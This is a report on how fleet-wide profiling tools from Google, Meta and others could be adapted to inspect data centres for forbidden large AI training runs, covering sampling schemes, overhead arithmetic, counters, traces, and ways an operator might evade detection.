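# Fleet-wide profiling in industry as a model for sampled inspection of AI training

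## How profilers sample a fleet, and what an inspector wants to know

Governments that agreed to limit the training of very large AI models would have to check on one another, both by finding secret data centres and by inspecting known ones. At a known site, the company or state that runs it (the operator) declares that its machines serve existing models to users or do other permitted work, and an outside inspector has to establish that no large training run is under way. Looking at the hardware settles little, because most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take "large" to mean, roughly, thousands of AI chips working for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International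 Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the party under inspection may be a well-resourced state determined to cheat, and they judge the check difficult.

Large computing companies own so many machines that nobody can say offhand what all of them are doing, and an inspector faces a similar problem. The companies run profilers, software that records what running programs do and how long it takes, across the whole fleet. They do this to save money, but the same tools might also work for an inspector who suspects wrongdoing.

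No agreement known to be in force by late November 2026 provides for such inspection, so the question is hypothetical for now. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an understanding between the two presidents, but it concerns military decisions. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a US-Chinese mechanism for warning of AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November.

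### Counters, sampled profiles and traces

*Datacenter-Scale Analysis and Optimization of GPU Machine Learning Workloads* (Wesolowski, Acun and colleagues, 2021) describes a type of server at Facebook with two ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight GPUs. A GPU is a type of accelerator, a chip built for AI computation. A profiler can record such a server's work as counters, a sampled profile or a trace.

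A counter is a running total that the hardware keeps. Each GPU contains tens to hundreds of small processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and one counter adds up the clock cycles in which a unit had work in progress. Software reads the total at intervals and subtracts the previous reading. If the total has risen by 1.2 billion over 1.5 billion cycles, the unit was active for 80% of the interval. This method is appealing largely because nobody has to alter the program being observed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), for instance, uses one such counter and the chip's clock speed to estimate how much arithmetic a GPU is doing.

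The weakness of counters is that they average everything together. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its monitoring software, describes the readings as "interval averages, not a kernel trace" (a kernel is one routine executed on a GPU). The software takes a reading once a second by default. An activity of 20% can mean that a fifth of the units worked throughout the interval, or that all of them worked for a fifth of it. A high reading also doesn't show what the work was for. NVIDIA supplies a test program whose only purpose is to generate load, and in the company's example it keeps a GPU's matrix-multiplication units about 93% active.

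A sampled profile estimates how much time a machine spends on each piece of code. The profiler interrupts the machine after a set number of milliseconds or events and records what is running at that instant; Meta describes its own profilers this way. If it interrupts one CPU core of the server 100 times a second for ten seconds, it collects 1,000 samples. If 300 of them fall in the function that loads training data, that function took about 30% of the core's time. The standard error, treating the samples as independent, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling works well for estimating totals, but the profiler records nothing between interrupts, so it usually misses brief or rare events and cannot reconstruct the exact order in which things happened. Luu argues in *Sampling v. tracing* that sampling profilers, though convenient, cannot handle large classes of performance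 problems.

A trace is a timeline of individual events. On the example server, it would list every kernel on each of the eight GPUs by name, start and duration, beside the CPU calls that launched them. Engineers can collect traces with tools such as Facebook's Kineto library and Dynolog, a monitoring daemon (a background program) that runs on each machine. A trace preserves the order of events but produces a lot of data. If each GPU ran 10,000 kernels a second, the server would produce almost seven billion kernel events a day, compared with about 690,000 readings for one counter read every second on all eight GPUs. Engineers therefore trace short windows. Wesolowski and colleagues note that Google's detailed profiling mode for TPUs, its own accelerators, also covers only small windows of a job.

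### The training step

What an inspector would hope to see in such a record depends on how training works. Training repeats one cycle, the training step, many thousands of times. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which a batch of examples goes through the model's layers. In simplified form, each layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to give an output *y* = *xW*. At the end, the program scores the model's prediction against the right answer, and this score is called the loss, *L*.

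Then comes the backward pass. The program works through the layers in reverse and calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer where the forward pass took one:

- ∂*L*/∂*x* = (∂*L*/∂*y*)*W*ᵀ, which goes on to the layer before;
- ∂*L*/∂*W* = *x*ᵀ(∂*L*/∂*y*), which is the gradient for the layer's own weights.

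So the backward pass needs roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new *W* is *W* − η ∂*L*/∂*W*, where η is a small number that sets the size of the move.

Serving a model leaves its weights unchanged, so it requires only the forward pass, with no gradients or optimizer updates. A trace that contains a backward pass and an optimizer update is therefore good evidence of training.

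Training also commonly involves sending far more data than answering users does. When a training run spans many servers, they commonly have to combine their gradients at each step, and the full gradient for a model of 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 140 gigabytes. The text a model sends to a user is only a few bytes per word. Scher and Thiergart use this gap in a proposal to put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it that can carry a model's answers but not gradients.

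A backward pass indicates training, but it doesn't show how large the run is. An agreement that forbids only large runs would leave many small ones legal, so an inspector would have to recognise training and also determine whether the run is large enough to be forbidden.

### Which machines, at which moments, and for how long

The first choice in designing a sampling scheme is which machines to measure. One option is to measure all of them, and *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses a month of GPU counters collected at ten-second intervals from every compute node of a system. Google-Wide Profiling, Google's fleet profiler, samples a small random subset of machines at any moment, according to passages of the company's 2010 paper that the blogger dirtysalt reproduced in *Google-Wide Profiling*. *Penrose* (2025) proposes even sparser sampling,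 collecting counters from the GPUs of very many users at an extremely low rate from each, though its evidence comes from a simulator and a 32-GPU testbed, not a deployment.

When to sample matters as much as which machines to sample. Meta starts its profilers with a certain probability rather than at fixed times, because profiling the same hosts at noon every day would hide how traffic varies. A fixed hour would bias a company's averages, but it would be much worse for an inspector, because an operator who knew the hour could pause the forbidden run, fill the GPUs with permitted work, and resume afterwards. The inspector therefore has to choose at random and keep the choice secret until sampling begins. Secrecy hardly matters to a company profiling its own machines.

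The remaining choices are the length of each observation and its detail. A window shorter than a training step may catch an unrepresentative piece of the step. Suppose a step lasts ten seconds and the optimizer update occupies the last 0.2 seconds. A one-second window that opens at a random moment overlaps the update with probability (1 + 0.2)/10, or 12%, while a ten-second window is certain to overlap it. The backward pass lasts much longer than the update, so a short window is more likely to catch it.

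On NVIDIA hardware, the continuous counters and the developer tools for detailed profiling compete for the same resources, so NVIDIA advises pausing the counters before using such a tool. The pause applies to every GPU under the same monitoring process, and the counters return blanks until someone resumes them. An inspector who wanted both continuous counters and occasional traces would therefore have gaps in the record, and would have to know which gaps had a legitimate cause.

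### What profiling costs across a fleet

Profiling slows the machine under observation. The slowdown is the overhead, the share of speed or capacity that a workload loses, and Google engineers told the Linux Plumbers Conference (2019) that it should usually stay below 2% if workloads are to tolerate it. The cost to the fleet can be far smaller, because three fractions multiply:

fleet-wide cost = overhead during profiling × share of time profiled × share of machines profiled

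A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 of the eight-GPU servers supplies 8,000 GPU-days of work every day (a GPU-day is one GPU working for one day). The overheads below are assumptions made for the arithmetic.

| Scheme | Overhead during profiling | Share of time | Share of machines | Fleet-wide cost | GPU-days lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profiling, 10 servers, 29 minutes each | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.08 |
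| Detailed profiling, every server, 29 minutes each | 5% | 2% | 100% | 0.1% | 8 |
| Counters on every server, all day | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 80 |

The scheme with the lowest total overhead loses about two GPU-hours a day across the fleet, a thousandth of what continuous recording loses. While it runs, though, it slows each profiled machine five times as much as continuous recording does. Published figures show the same pattern. In the passages that dirtysalt reproduced, Google's overhead is at most a few percent on a machine during profiling and below 0.01% in aggregate.

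The multiplication assumes that machines work independently, but in a large training run they generally do not. Servers that combine their gradients at every step wait for the slowest one. If one server in a synchronised group of 500 runs 5% slower, each of the other 499 may lose almost as much time. Servers that answer users' requests mostly work alone or in small groups, so the simple formula should be close to right for an honest operator who only serves models.

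### Estimating an average and finding one job

So far the inspector and the company look like customers for the same product. They part ways over what they want from the samples.

A company wants to know how its fleet spends its time. Wesolowski and colleagues write the average utilisation of *N* identical resources over a period *T* as

*u* = (1 / *TN*) Σₜ Σₙ *u*(*n*, *t*)

where *u*(*n*, *t*) is 1 if resource *n* is busy at time *t* and 0 if it is not. Facebook recorded nearly every workload and could add up the terms directly. A company that samples would draw, say, 1,000 random pairs of GPU and moment and take the average of those. If the true figure is 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), about 1.5 percentage points, and it is about the same for a fleet of a hundred thousand GPUs as for a fleet of a million. Unequal sampling does no harm either. Meta gives each sample a weight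 that corrects for how often its host was profiled, so that a sample from a host with half the chance of selection counts double.

Suppose an agreement covers a million accelerators and one forbidden run occupies 5,000 of them, or 0.5%. The run can shift the fleet-wide average by at most half a percentage point, which is well within the sampling error. A company would be right to ignore the run, but it is the only thing that matters to the inspector. About five of 1,000 random samples would land on it. If legal small-scale training took up a tenth of the fleet, about a hundred other samples would also show training, and the inspector would have to tell the two kinds apart. The chance of exposing the run depends on the number of samples, the run's share of the fleet and the odds of recognising the run when a sample lands on it.

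Excluding machines from profiling also matters more to an inspector than to a company. If a company exempts its most delicate 1% of machines, its average shifts by at most one percentage point. In a fleet of a million accelerators, the same exemption covers 10,000, enough for two forbidden runs of this size, and no weighting of the other samples will reveal them. A forbidden training run also has a reason to hide from the profiler, unlike the ordinary programs on a company's fleet.

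People could reasonably hold four different views on what an inspector should take from industry. The first is that it is enough to sample a few machines, chosen at random and at random moments, because each sample takes so few resources that the inspector can keep sampling until a run is unlikely to escape notice. The second is that every accelerator should be recorded all the time. This is in the spirit of *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which concludes from a study of past arms-control treaties that continuous monitoring should come first and on-site inspection should back it up. The third is that the inspector should request short, detailed traces, because averages cannot show the sequence of events that makes up a training step. The fourth, more sceptical view is that none of these records is worth much as evidence while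 the operator controls the software that produces them.

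## The case for sampling a few machines at random moments

Profiling a live machine takes time away from its normal work, so engineers who wanted to profile whole data centres had to take few measurements, each with little overhead. The systems they built measure a small, random set of machines, and only at scattered moments on each. Proposals for inspectors to work this way can draw on almost three decades of practice, though most of it concerns CPUs.

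Sampling moments on a single machine is the older technique. Anderson, Berc and colleagues (1997) described a profiler called DCPI in *Continuous Profiling*. They built it at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation to run all the time on machines in ordinary use. A counter in the processor triggers an interrupt after a set number of clock cycles, and DCPI records which instruction is due to run next. DCPI picks a new number at random each time, between 60K and 64K cycles, because interrupts at a fixed interval might synchronize with a loop in the program and repeatedly land on the same part of it.

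On a 333 MHz processor this came to about 5,200 samples a second, and most workloads ran only 1–3% slower. A benchmark built on the gcc compiler ran 4–10% slower. It starts a new process for each of 56 files, so it benefited little from the effort DCPI saves by merging repeated samples from the same process. DCPI also had two properties that would be useful to an inspector. It could profile unmodified programs, including the operating system, and in a typical week-long run it identified the program behind all but about 0.05% of samples.

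### Google-Wide Profiling

Even 1–3% is a lot across a fleet. On 100,000 machines it amounts to the work of 1,000 to 3,000 of them. Google-Wide Profiling avoids most of this cost by leaving nearly all machines alone at any given moment. Google's engineers published the design in 2010 as *Google-Wide Profiling*, a paper in the journal *IEEE Micro*. The passages of the paper that the blogger dirtysalt reproduced set out how the system collects a profile:

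1. A central database lists every machine in the fleet. The collector, the part of the system that gathers profiles, periodically fetches this list.
2. The collector draws a random set of machines from the list.
3. It switches on profiling remotely on the machines it has drawn, through a daemon on each.
4. Each machine samples one type of hardware event, such as clock cycles or cache misses, for several seconds and then moves on to the next. The whole visit takes a few minutes.
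5. The machine hands over its samples in raw form, as memory addresses. A separate group of machines does the symbolization, which means looking up the function that each address belongs to.

Concentrating the samples on a few machines gives a usable profile of each one. At DCPI's rate, ten seconds on one processor yields about 52,000 samples. If the engineers had spread the same number of samples over every machine, each would have contributed only a handful, too few to tell what it was doing. Concentrated sampling suits an inspector, since a visit to a suspicious machine ought to reveal something about it.

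Google reports two figures for profiling overhead. The overhead on a machine is "less than a few percent" while the profiler is active. The engineers measured this on benchmark programs and set the sampling rates cautiously to stay within it. The aggregate overhead for the whole fleet is below 0.01%.

Together the two figures give a rough limit on how much profiling Google did. If profiling slows a machine by 2% and the aggregate loss is below 0.01%, the average machine is profiled less than 0.5% of the time (0.01% ÷ 2%), or about seven minutes a day. The true figure may be much lower, because Google gave only upper bounds. An inspector could profile ten times as much and still reduce the fleet's capacity by less than 0.1%, which is hard to call a burden on an operator who has agreed to inspection.

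### Testing whether a thin sample is representative

A sample this sparse might misrepresent the fleet, and Google's engineers had no complete profile to compare it with. They tested it indirectly, in part by checking whether the daily profiles were stable. They reasoned that a fleet's real mix of work changes slowly, so profiles that varied widely from day to day would suggest too few samples.

They summarised each profile by its entropy:

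*H*(*W*) = −Σᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ) log *p*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *W* is the profile, each *x*ᵢ is one entry in it, such as an application or a function, and *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the share of samples that fall on that entry. Entropy is high when the samples are spread over many entries and low when a few entries account for most of them. Suppose search accounts for 50% of the samples, video for 30% and advertising for 20%. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. The entropy of Google's daily profiles by application stayed within a narrow range.

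Entropy takes no account of which entry has which share. If search fell to 30% the next day and video rose to 50%, the entropy would still be 1.49 bits. So the engineers also calculated the Manhattan distance between two profiles *X* and *Y*, which adds up the differences in share over the *k* largest entries:

*M*(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ |*p*_X(*x*ᵢ) − *p*_Y(*x*ᵢ)|

An entry missing from *Y* counts as zero there. For the two days in the example, *M* = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, a large change that entropy alone would not have shown.

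Google's engineers also checked the samples against the company's ordinary monitoring system, which covers every machine but in much less detail, recording measures such as total CPU use. The CPU time they calculated from the sampled profiles agreed with the total from this system.

These are sensible tests of an average, and Google's results are decent evidence that sparse random sampling gives an accurate one. Such an average can cover many kinds of work. *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, a 2015 study by Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues, measured live jobs on more than 20,000 Google machines over three years and found thousands of different applications.

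A profile that passes every stability test can still be useless to an inspector, though. If the forbidden run that occupies 0.5% of a fleet displaces some of the search work, so that search drops from 50% to 49.5%, the Manhattan distance over all four entries between the day before and the day after is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. If each profile rests on 1,000 independent samples, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.05 between two days with exactly the same work. With 100,000 samples a day, the noise falls to about 0.005, but ordinary changes in demand could still easily hide the run. If the engineers count only the three largest entries, the run's own entry is left out of the calculation. A run that started before the inspections would appear in every daily profile and make no difference to the distance between them.

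The cross-check seems more worth borrowing. An inspector could compare the work implied by the samples with a total that the operator would find harder to alter, such as the electricity delivered to the site. A large gap would mean that some machines were doing work that the samples missed.

### Strobelight and the run probability

Meta's version of the idea is Strobelight, a system that starts and coordinates other profilers on all the company's production machines. In January 2025 Meta counted 42 of these profilers, including ones for memory, for delays in answering requests, and for AI work on GPUs. Engineers can start any of them on demand or schedule them through a configuration file. They can also write a short script and have Strobelight run it on any number of machines within hours. A few default profilers start automatically on every machine at intervals, so that some data already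 exists when a service goes wrong.

Google's collector draws machines from a list, while Strobelight begins with a target number of samples for each service and calculates how often the profiler must run to reach it. In Meta's example, a service called Soft Server occupies 1,000 hosts, and the target is 40,000 samples of CPU cycles an hour, an average of 40 per host. Strobelight has the host count but initially lacks data on how busy the CPUs are, and an idle CPU produces few cycles to sample. It therefore starts with a low run probability, the chance that a given host will run the profiler at a given opportunity.

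Some invented numbers show how the adjustment could work. Suppose each host has one opportunity a minute and the initial run probability is 1%. The 1,000 hosts have 60,000 opportunities an hour between them, so the profiler runs about 600 times. If each run collects 50 samples, the hourly total is 30,000, a quarter short of the target. The next day Strobelight compares the result with the target and changes the probability. Meta describes the calculation only as very simple, but scaling in proportion would do the job:

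new run probability = 1% × 40,000 / 30,000 = 1.33%

The profiler now runs about 800 times an hour and collects 40,000 samples. Strobelight adjusts the probability of profiling every service at Meta each day, lowering it for services that become busier and raising it for those that become idle.

The probabilities can also differ between hosts of the same service. When two services share a host, Strobelight applies whichever configuration yields more samples. Suppose that half the Soft Server hosts share with a heavily profiled neighbour and so run the profiler four times as often as the rest. They contribute 32,000 of the 40,000 samples, and the other half contributes 8,000. If a function takes up 10% of CPU time on the shared hosts and 30% on the others, the true average is 20%, assuming that both groups are equally busy. Simply counting samples gives a different answer:

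(3,200 + 2,400) / 40,000 = 14%

Strobelight's sample weights correct this. With weights in inverse proportion to the run probability, each sample from the less-profiled hosts counts four times:

(3,200 × 1 + 2,400 × 4) / (32,000 × 1 + 8,000 × 4) = 12,800 / 64,000 = 20%

An engineer at Meta searched these profiles for accidental copies of large arrays and found one on a busy path in one of the company's largest advertising services. He fixed it by adding one character to the code, and Meta estimates that this saves 15,000 servers' worth of capacity a year. The copy happened so often that random samples kept catching it, so a complete record wasn't necessary. A training run repeats the same steps for months, which is perhaps the best reason to think that random samples would catch those steps too.

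An inspector could adopt the random run probability almost unchanged, but the target per service would cause more trouble. It lets a small service receive as many samples as a big one, which is useful when someone reliable has drawn up the list of services. An operator with something to hide, though, could register thousands of trivial services, each with its own target, and use up the inspector's sampling budget on them. It would be safer to set the probability per accelerator, regardless of how the operator labels the work.

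Symbolization, the translation of memory addresses into function names, would also be awkward. Strobelight sends addresses to a separate service because translating them on the profiled host would take too much computation. That service has already processed the debugging data for each of Meta's production programs, and the data for one program can run to gigabytes. An outside inspector would need the same kind of data for the operator's programs, many of them secret. Without it, the inspector would receive only addresses, with no function names.

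### Small jobs and targeted profiling

Google's engineers acknowledged that their default sampling rate, though high enough for a reliable overall profile, might yield too few samples from applications that use few cycles across the fleet. Raising the rate everywhere to catch these applications would have added too much overhead. Sampled inspection of AI training could miss small jobs for the same reason.

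Suppose an agreement covers a million accelerators, and an inspector takes *n* = 10,000 random samples, each of one accelerator at one moment. If a job occupies a share *p* of the accelerators, about *np* of the samples will be of accelerators running that job. The relative standard error of the job's estimated size is √((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

| Accelerators in the job | Share of the total | Expected samples on the job | Relative error of its estimated size |
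|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 500 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1 | 100% |

The last row is useless to a company, which can't optimise an application from one sample or rely on an estimate of its size that may be wrong by 100%. It is more useful to an inspector, because a single sample can reveal that the job exists if the sample is detailed enough to be recognisable as training. The inspector can then ask for more. A job of 100 accelerators is also far smaller than a large training run, which would use thousands.

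Small jobs matter more if they are pieces of a large one. An operator could register the 5,000-accelerator run as 50 applications of 100 accelerators each. In a profile sorted by application, each piece would receive one sample on average, and about 18 of the 50 would receive none. An analyst who read the profile from the top, as a performance engineer does, would never reach these pieces. The run as a whole would still receive about 50 samples, because the sampling selects accelerators regardless of application name. An inspector should therefore judge each sample separately before grouping any of them.

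Google used targeted profiling for small applications. The collector samples only the machines that run a chosen application, and because there are few of them, it can sample them much more often. If an application runs on 200 of 100,000 machines, a random draw of 100 machines from the whole fleet includes an average of 0.2 machines that run it. A targeted draw of ten machines from the 200 includes ten, which is fifty times as many, and requires a tenth as many visits.

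Targeting works only when somebody knows where the application is running. It would help an inspector check a declared workload, or sample the machines near one that appeared to be training, but it would not find an undeclared run, because the inspector would not know which machines to target. Any extra sampling would have to select machines by something harder to fake than an application's name, perhaps the building or the group of accelerators that share fast network links.

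Sharing machines makes the results less accurate still. Jnagal, Eranian and Rogers (2019), in *Scaling performance profiling infrastructure for data centers*, explained that Google runs all its work in containers, which separate the programs on one machine, and has to assign samples taken across the machine to containers afterwards. This loses information, and the errors grow as machines get bigger. Google also counts events separately for each container, but the Linux kernel then has more state to save and restore whenever it switches between containers, which can disturb the programs. On a crowded machine, some of a small job's activity could therefore be attributed to another job. Such errors are less likely to hide a large training run, which normally has its accelerators to itself.

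### What companies have published about accelerators

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from CPUs. On a GPU server, a CPU profile shows the code that prepares data and launches work on the accelerators, but not the accelerators' own work. Meta's 42 profilers include AI and GPU profilers, but the two default profilers it describes in detail both record CPU events, and it gives no run probability or overhead for the GPU ones.

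Google has published more about its TPUs, but its accounts are about bookkeeping or about profiling particular jobs. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, studied the TPU fleet that Google uses for its internal work and measured its efficiency as a product of three fractions:

fleet efficiency = scheduling × runtime × program

The scheduling fraction is the share of the fleet's chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. The runtime fraction is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it saves. The program fraction is the computation's ideal running time divided by its actual running time. The efficiency is the product of the three, so if they were 96%, 90% and 50%, it would be about 43%.

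The study breaks the fleet down by job size and by whether a job trains a model, serves users or processes requests in bulk, which is almost exactly what an inspector would want to know. But Google presumably gets this breakdown from its own job records, so it doesn't need to infer from random samples which chips are training. An inspector who relied on such records would have to trust the operator.

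One detail of the study does favour random sampling. The scheduler avoids moving the largest jobs because restarting them takes so many resources. A big training run is therefore likely to stay on the same machines for long stretches, and an operator who moved it off them before each inspection would have to restart it each time.

Google's current tool for recording activity on its accelerators is XProf, which works on both TPUs and GPUs. Hundt, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say in *XProf* that it can monitor thousands of chips with an overhead below 1%. OpenXLA, the open-source project that maintains the tool, gives typical overheads during profiling of under 1% on TPUs and under 5% on GPUs in its documentation, *XProf*. In a poster on the system, Hundt and colleagues report a CPU overhead of less than 0.28% on TPUs and about 2.3% on GPUs during intensive work with language models. These figures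 don't all measure the same thing, and they come from the people who make the tool.

Still, even the highest of these overheads would allow a good deal of sampling. At an overhead of 5%, an inspector could profile each GPU for 0.2% of the time, or almost three minutes a day, and stay within the 0.01% aggregate overhead that Google reported for CPUs. At 1%, the same limit would allow about 14 minutes a day on each TPU. The actual overhead could be higher where many accelerators work in step, because they all wait for the slowest.

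The bigger obstacle is that XProf can capture a trace from outside a running program only if someone has already added a line to that program to start a profiler server, according to OpenXLA's *Profiling JAX computations with XProf*. DCPI did not require any change to the programs it profiled. A collector that picked accelerators at random and contacted them through XProf would get traces only from programs whose developers had agreed to be profiled, and the developer of a forbidden training program could leave out the line. The inspector could require the line in every program and treat a missing reply as suspicious, but would then have to investigate every time a program crashed or an engineer forgot to add the line.

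If that problem were solved, a newer feature would work well with random draws. Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) introduces continuous profiling snapshots, which keep roughly the last 90 seconds of TPU activity in a two-gigabyte buffer in the host's memory. Google designed the feature for engineers who start a trace by hand too late to catch a fault. An inspector could draw a machine at random and request its buffer without warning. The snapshot would cover the minute and a half before the request, when the operator did not yet know which machine would be inspected. If a training step lasts ten seconds, the snapshot would contain at least eight complete steps.

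## The case for recording every accelerator all the time

Google's snapshot buffer holds about 90 seconds of activity and discards everything older. An agreement could instead require operators to record every accelerator continuously and keep the recordings. An inspector who profiles each GPU for three random minutes a day has no record of the other 1,437 minutes. A continuous record has no such gaps, so an operator gains nothing by guessing when the next sample will come. It also captures brief events, such as a job that takes over the machines for an hour each night.

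Inspectors can also check a continuous record long after the fact. Suppose a whistleblower reports in June that a site trained a forbidden model in February. Random samples from February might include a few suspicious moments, but a complete record should show which accelerators were busy and when they started and stopped. Those facts largely determine whether a run was big enough to break the agreement.

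The value of recording every accelerator all the time depends on how much detail it is practical to record. Companies have collected counters continuously for years, and a few have recently managed to collect traces continuously.

### Continuous counters at Facebook

Facebook was collecting counter readings this way by 2021. Wesolowski and colleagues describe a library that runs inside each job and reads counters from every streaming multiprocessor of every GPU. The counters cover elapsed and active cycles, instructions, and active warps (a warp is a group of 32 threads that the GPU schedules together). A daemon on the server combines the results with other measurements and logs them every ten seconds by default. This is often enough to show phase changes in a typical training job. The engineers rarely saw overhead above 1%.

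The library reads the counters at least twice a second, much more often than the daemon logs them, because the counters are only 32 bits wide and can overflow in under a second, returning to zero after about 4.29 billion. If a count rises by 5 billion a second, subtracting the previous reading after half a second gives the correct increase of 2.5 billion. After a full second, the counter has overflowed once and the subtraction gives only 0.71 billion. A late reading can therefore make a busy GPU look nearly idle, which would mislead an inspector more than a missing reading would.

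Reading the counters too often can also make them overflow. When Facebook's engineers issued too many reads across processes and GPUs, some reads took more than a second and the counters overflowed, so the engineers limited collection to one process per GPU. This hardly mattered at Facebook, which seldom put two jobs on one GPU, but an inspector would have to make sure that no second process went uncounted.

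Facebook's engineers chose not to sample because complete records are more accurate and make the software simpler, and they considered 1% an acceptable price. Complete records also let them account for the capacity of the whole fleet. They multiplied five shares:

- the share of servers in a fit state to run jobs;
- the share of those servers that were busy;
- the share of GPUs on busy servers that jobs had claimed;
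- the share of cycles in which the claimed GPUs were working;
- the share of streaming multiprocessors in use during those cycles.

In their example of an invented fleet of 10,000 servers, the product is 24.3%.

An inspector could also use the same accounts to check for concealed training, because they must list every server as working, idle or under repair. If an operator listed 5% of 10,000 eight-GPU servers as under repair, those servers would hold 4,000 GPUs, not far short of the 5,000-accelerator run considered earlier. A visitor to the building could check whether they were drawing power.

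However, the detailed counts came only from jobs that loaded the library, which was nearly all of them at Facebook. For the rest, Facebook would have had only the coarser GPU readings that the daemon collected separately.

### Dynolog and the counters it reads

Dynolog, which Facebook's parent company Meta released as open-source software in 2022, does its continuous monitoring from outside the program. It reads CPU, disk and network use from the Linux kernel. It can also read the CPU's own hardware counters, for events such as cache misses and memory reads, as *Dynolog* explains. For GPUs it relies on NVIDIA's monitoring software, DCGM. The default list includes twelve of DCGM's profiling metrics, which cover:

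- how busy the chip and its streaming multiprocessors are;
- the activity of the matrix-multiplication units and of the units for double-, single- and half-precision arithmetic;
- traffic to the GPU's memory;
- data sent and received over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server, and over NVLink, which connects GPUs to one another.

Dynolog reports the GPU metrics every ten seconds by default and the others every minute.

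Meta's *AI Observability* (2023) describes how Dynolog runs on all the company's hosts and attributes each job's resource use to the job's owner. Meta also uses the DCGM metrics to estimate how much arithmetic each GPU does. It multiplies the activity of each type of arithmetic unit by that unit's peak speed and adds the results. If a chip's matrix units can do 1,000 trillion calculations a second and are active 40% of the time, the estimate is 400 trillion a second. Meta checked its estimates against a more exact method, which gave results less than 10% higher. That method has too much overhead to run continuously.

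An estimate of total calculations may be the most useful thing an inspector could get from continuous counters. At 400 trillion calculations a second each, 5,000 accelerators running for 90 days would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. An agreement could set its limit as a total number of calculations. Random samples could estimate the total for a fleet about as well, but a continuous record gives a total for each accelerator, which the inspector can add up for any suspicious group. The estimate doesn't show whether the calculations were for training.

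Even continuous counters can involve sampling, because some GPUs cannot collect every metric at once. On NVIDIA's T4, for example, the metrics for double-, single- and half-precision arithmetic belong to different groups. Dynolog's default list includes all three, so DCGM switches between the groups and estimates each metric from part of the interval. NVIDIA warns that requesting these metrics too often produces zeros.

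Recording that is meant to cover every accelerator can also miss some. The open-source version of Dynolog leaves GPU monitoring off by default. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, its fleet-monitoring agent collects DCGM readings from enrolled machines, so somebody has to enrol them first. In *EROICA*, a paper about a system that Alibaba uses to diagnose slow training jobs, Guan, Yin and colleagues (2025) write that complete hardware monitoring is hard to achieve because engineers keep adding and removing servers. An inspector would need an independent list of accelerators to compare with the record, which would reveal, for example, a machine that had sent no data for a month.

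### Why traces are harder to keep

A counter takes up the same space no matter how busy the GPU is, but a trace grows with every event, and the software has to write, move and store each entry.

Published measurements show how much data detailed profiling can produce. In *FLARE*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion weights on 512 GPUs and recorded the training with the profiler built into PyTorch, a common framework for AI programs. The profiler produced a 5.5-gigabyte log file for each training step, or 451 megabytes after compression. They don't specify whether the file covered one GPU or all 512. Guan and colleagues put the output of detailed profiling at about 100 megabytes a second for each worker, the process that runs one GPU's share of the training. Their figure includes hardware readings taken 10,000 times a second. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs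 would produce about a terabyte a second, or 86 petabytes a day.

Detailed tracing can also disrupt the job. In *ARGUS*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) left two ordinary profilers running throughout a training job. PyTorch's profiler lengthened each step by 20–44% and eventually used up the available memory. With NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, training on eight GPUs began to produce invalid numbers at the tenth step, and training on 32 GPUs hung while they were exchanging data. Neither failure occurred without the profiler. An honest operator would have good reason to refuse an inspector who proposed to run such tools for months.

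Finer detail adds more overhead. *Xtrace* (2026) reports that two existing tools for recording what happens inside a kernel slowed three production kernels by 3.8–28.4% and 11.8–75.6%, respectively. Continuous tracing is practical only if engineers decide what to leave out.

### FLARE: recording selected operations

Most of the work in training a large language model is matrix multiplication and communication between GPUs. FLARE, which runs at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, records the main kernels that do this work and skips most of the others. It also records certain Python functions that often cause delays, such as those that load data or make the CPU wait for the GPU.

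FLARE intercepts each chosen function when the program calls it, so engineers don't have to edit the training framework. To time a GPU kernel, it inserts markers called CUDA events into the GPU's queue of work. A background thread checks the markers later, while training continues.

FLARE's overhead on 1,024 GPUs averaged 0.43% with three frameworks for training language models and 1.02% with a framework for recommendation models. In a separate test on 16 GPUs, it wrote at most 0.78 megabytes per GPU per step. That was 0.39% of what PyTorch's profiler wrote on its fullest setting, which implies that the profiler wrote about 200 megabytes. Ant Group has run FLARE on a cluster of 6,000 GPUs for more than eight months.

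An operator might try to hide a training run in whatever FLARE ignores. Cui and colleagues have a partial answer, although they designed it to find inefficient code. FLARE looks for periods when the CPU has launched a recorded kernel but the GPU has not started it, which means that the GPU is busy with something unrecorded. It adds these periods up and calculates

*V* = *T*(unrecorded) / (*T*(step) − *T*(between steps))

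If a step takes 10 seconds, including 0.5 seconds between the main parts of two steps, and the GPU spends 0.95 seconds on unrecorded kernels, then *V* is 0.95/(10 − 0.5), or 10%. Cui and colleagues measured 9% in a well-optimised job and 28% in one with three kinds of unoptimised operations. An inspector could ask for an explanation of any unusually high value. But the method works only if some recorded kernels are queued, so it could not measure a program made up entirely of kernels that FLARE did not recognise.

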